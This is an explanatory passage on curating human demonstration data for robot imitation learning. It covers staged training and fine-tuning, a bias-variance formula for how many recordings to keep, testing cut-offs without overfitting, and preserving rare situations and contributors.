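A developer who uses only behavior cloning has a good reason to filter strictly before the last stage of training. Chen and colleagues, who developed Demo-SCORE, point out that a policy trained on a mixture of strategies will sometimes use an unreliable one. Suppose 80% of demonstrations use a grasp that works for the robot 90% of the time, and the rest use one that works 30% of the time. A policy that chooses grasps in the same proportions will succeed 78% of the time, compared with 90% if it used only the reliable grasp.

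Mixed data may still help in pre-training, and fine-tuning on selected recordings can then determine which strategy the policy uses. The café experiment with volunteers' recordings followed this order, and performance improved on some tasks but fell on another.

The REAL-I teams also trained in stages. NUS-CLEAR first used about 1,000 recordings per model from an earlier round, then the small filtered set from the venue. Without the second stage, the model did much worse in the final's setting, though the task was the same and only details such as lighting and calibration had changed. RCL-Lab also found that a little data from the venue could matter more than a much larger set from elsewhere.

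Fine-tuning on a small, clean set can make a policy forget what it learned earlier. To guard against this, NUS-CLEAR tested saved versions of the policy on the recordings it had filtered out and chose the version that best predicted the actions in them. A policy that had forgotten how to deal with odd situations was expected to predict these actions badly. Filtered-out recordings can therefore still be useful, though Wang, Chen and colleagues warn that prediction accuracy doesn't always match success on the robot.

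Staged training isn't always necessary. A third team, Deeptouch.ai, earned the only full score on any task in the final with a small diffusion policy trained from scratch on all 1,000 demonstrations of a bottle-handling task.

### How much to remove

Kulkarni and colleagues give an approximate formula for the error after keeping the best k recordings:

error(k) ≈ σ²(k) + C·d/(kT)

The first term is the average variance of the demonstrators' actions in the same state, which falls as the developer removes shaky recordings. The second is the error from having too little data. It grows with the policy's complexity, d, and shrinks as the number of state-action pairs, kT, increases. T is the length of a recording, and C is a constant.

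Suppose there are 300 recordings, with a variance of 1 in the best hundred, 2 in the middle hundred and 4 in the worst hundred. The table gives the total error for three values of C·d/T.

| Kept | Simple policy (50) | Medium (300) | Complex (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **1.5** | 4.0 | 11.0 |
| 200 | 1.75 | **3.0** | 6.5 |
| 300 | 2.5 | 3.33 | **5.67** |

The right amount of data to keep from the same set of recordings is a third, two thirds or all of it, depending on the policy. *Architecture-Dependent Effects of Data Curation in Robot Manipulation Imitation Learning*, a Stanford student project by Baker-Matsuoka, similarly found that recurrent cloning benefited from consistent, high-quality demonstrations, while a diffusion policy benefited from broad coverage.

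A developer usually can't solve the formula because measuring σ²(k) requires several people's actions in the same state, which she rarely has. The formula also omits coverage. Kulkarni and colleagues note that filtering improves the policy only if the remaining recordings include the states that matter for the task.

When Lee and colleagues don't know how many demonstrations are good, they keep half. If 900 of 1,000 are good, this throws away at least 400 good ones. If only 300 are good, at least 200 poor ones stay.

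Having a reviewer grade a small random sample gives a better starting point for deciding how many demonstrations to remove. If 10 of 50 are poor, the share of poor demonstrations in the full dataset is probably between 11% and 33%. The developer could first remove the lowest-scoring 11%, then try larger cuts, testing a policy trained on the remaining data each time.

A policy trained on selected demonstrations should be compared with one trained on a random selection of the same size, to test whether the selection method is informative, and with one trained on the full dataset, to test whether discarding demonstrations helps. *Shades of Success* (2026) compared the 100 highest-scoring demonstrations with 100 random ones on two tasks. Policies trained on the highest-scoring demonstrations succeeded in 9 of 10 runs on each task, while those trained on random ones succeeded in 5 and 6. This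 suggests that the scores contain useful information, but without a policy trained on all the demonstrations, it doesn't show that discarding any of them was worthwhile.

Trying many cut-offs also tends to make the best one look better than it is. If five policies, each trained with a different cut-off, all have a true success rate of 60% and each gets 20 test runs, the highest score will average 72.5%. The developer should test the best-scoring policy again on new runs before deleting any demonstrations.

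### When one person is the only source

A filter can remove an entire kind of situation from the data if its score correlates with that situation. In one REAL-I task, the robot had to scan a parcel, and it had to flip the parcel first if the label faced down. Demonstrations with a flip took longer, so a strict limit on duration would have deleted many of them and left the robot unable to handle such parcels. Deeptouch.ai instead searched the longer half of the recordings for the extra gripper movement of a flip, checked the results by hand and gave the flip demonstrations double weight.

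*SIEVE* (2026) takes a similar precaution when selecting recordings. It groups short stretches of movement into recurring types and describes each recording by the types it contains. It then divides the number of recordings to keep among the combinations of types and chooses typical, easily learned recordings within each combination, so it doesn't rank all recordings on a single scale.

Dropping whole contributors carries the greatest risk of losing variety. Suppose 100 people each record 100 demonstrations in their own kitchens, and the developer wants to remove a tenth of the recordings. If she drops the ten weakest contributors, she loses ten kitchens. If she drops each person's ten worst recordings instead, she keeps every kitchen but also more of the clumsy recordings. The added variety may be worth the lower quality. Kulkarni and colleagues cite research by Lin and colleagues, who found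 that for robot manipulation the diversity of environments matters more than the amount of data.

A contributor may also be the only one who opens the oven from a wheelchair, works with one hand or uses an unusual latch. Those recordings may score badly only because they are slow or different. As in the example of the handle, reducing their weight does little harm in situations that nobody else recorded, but removing them leaves the robot with no example. The developer could list the situations that only one person supplied, exempt them from automatic removal, and pay that person or someone in a similar home to record them again. Fabricated recordings should not be exempt, since they don't show how anyone really does the task.
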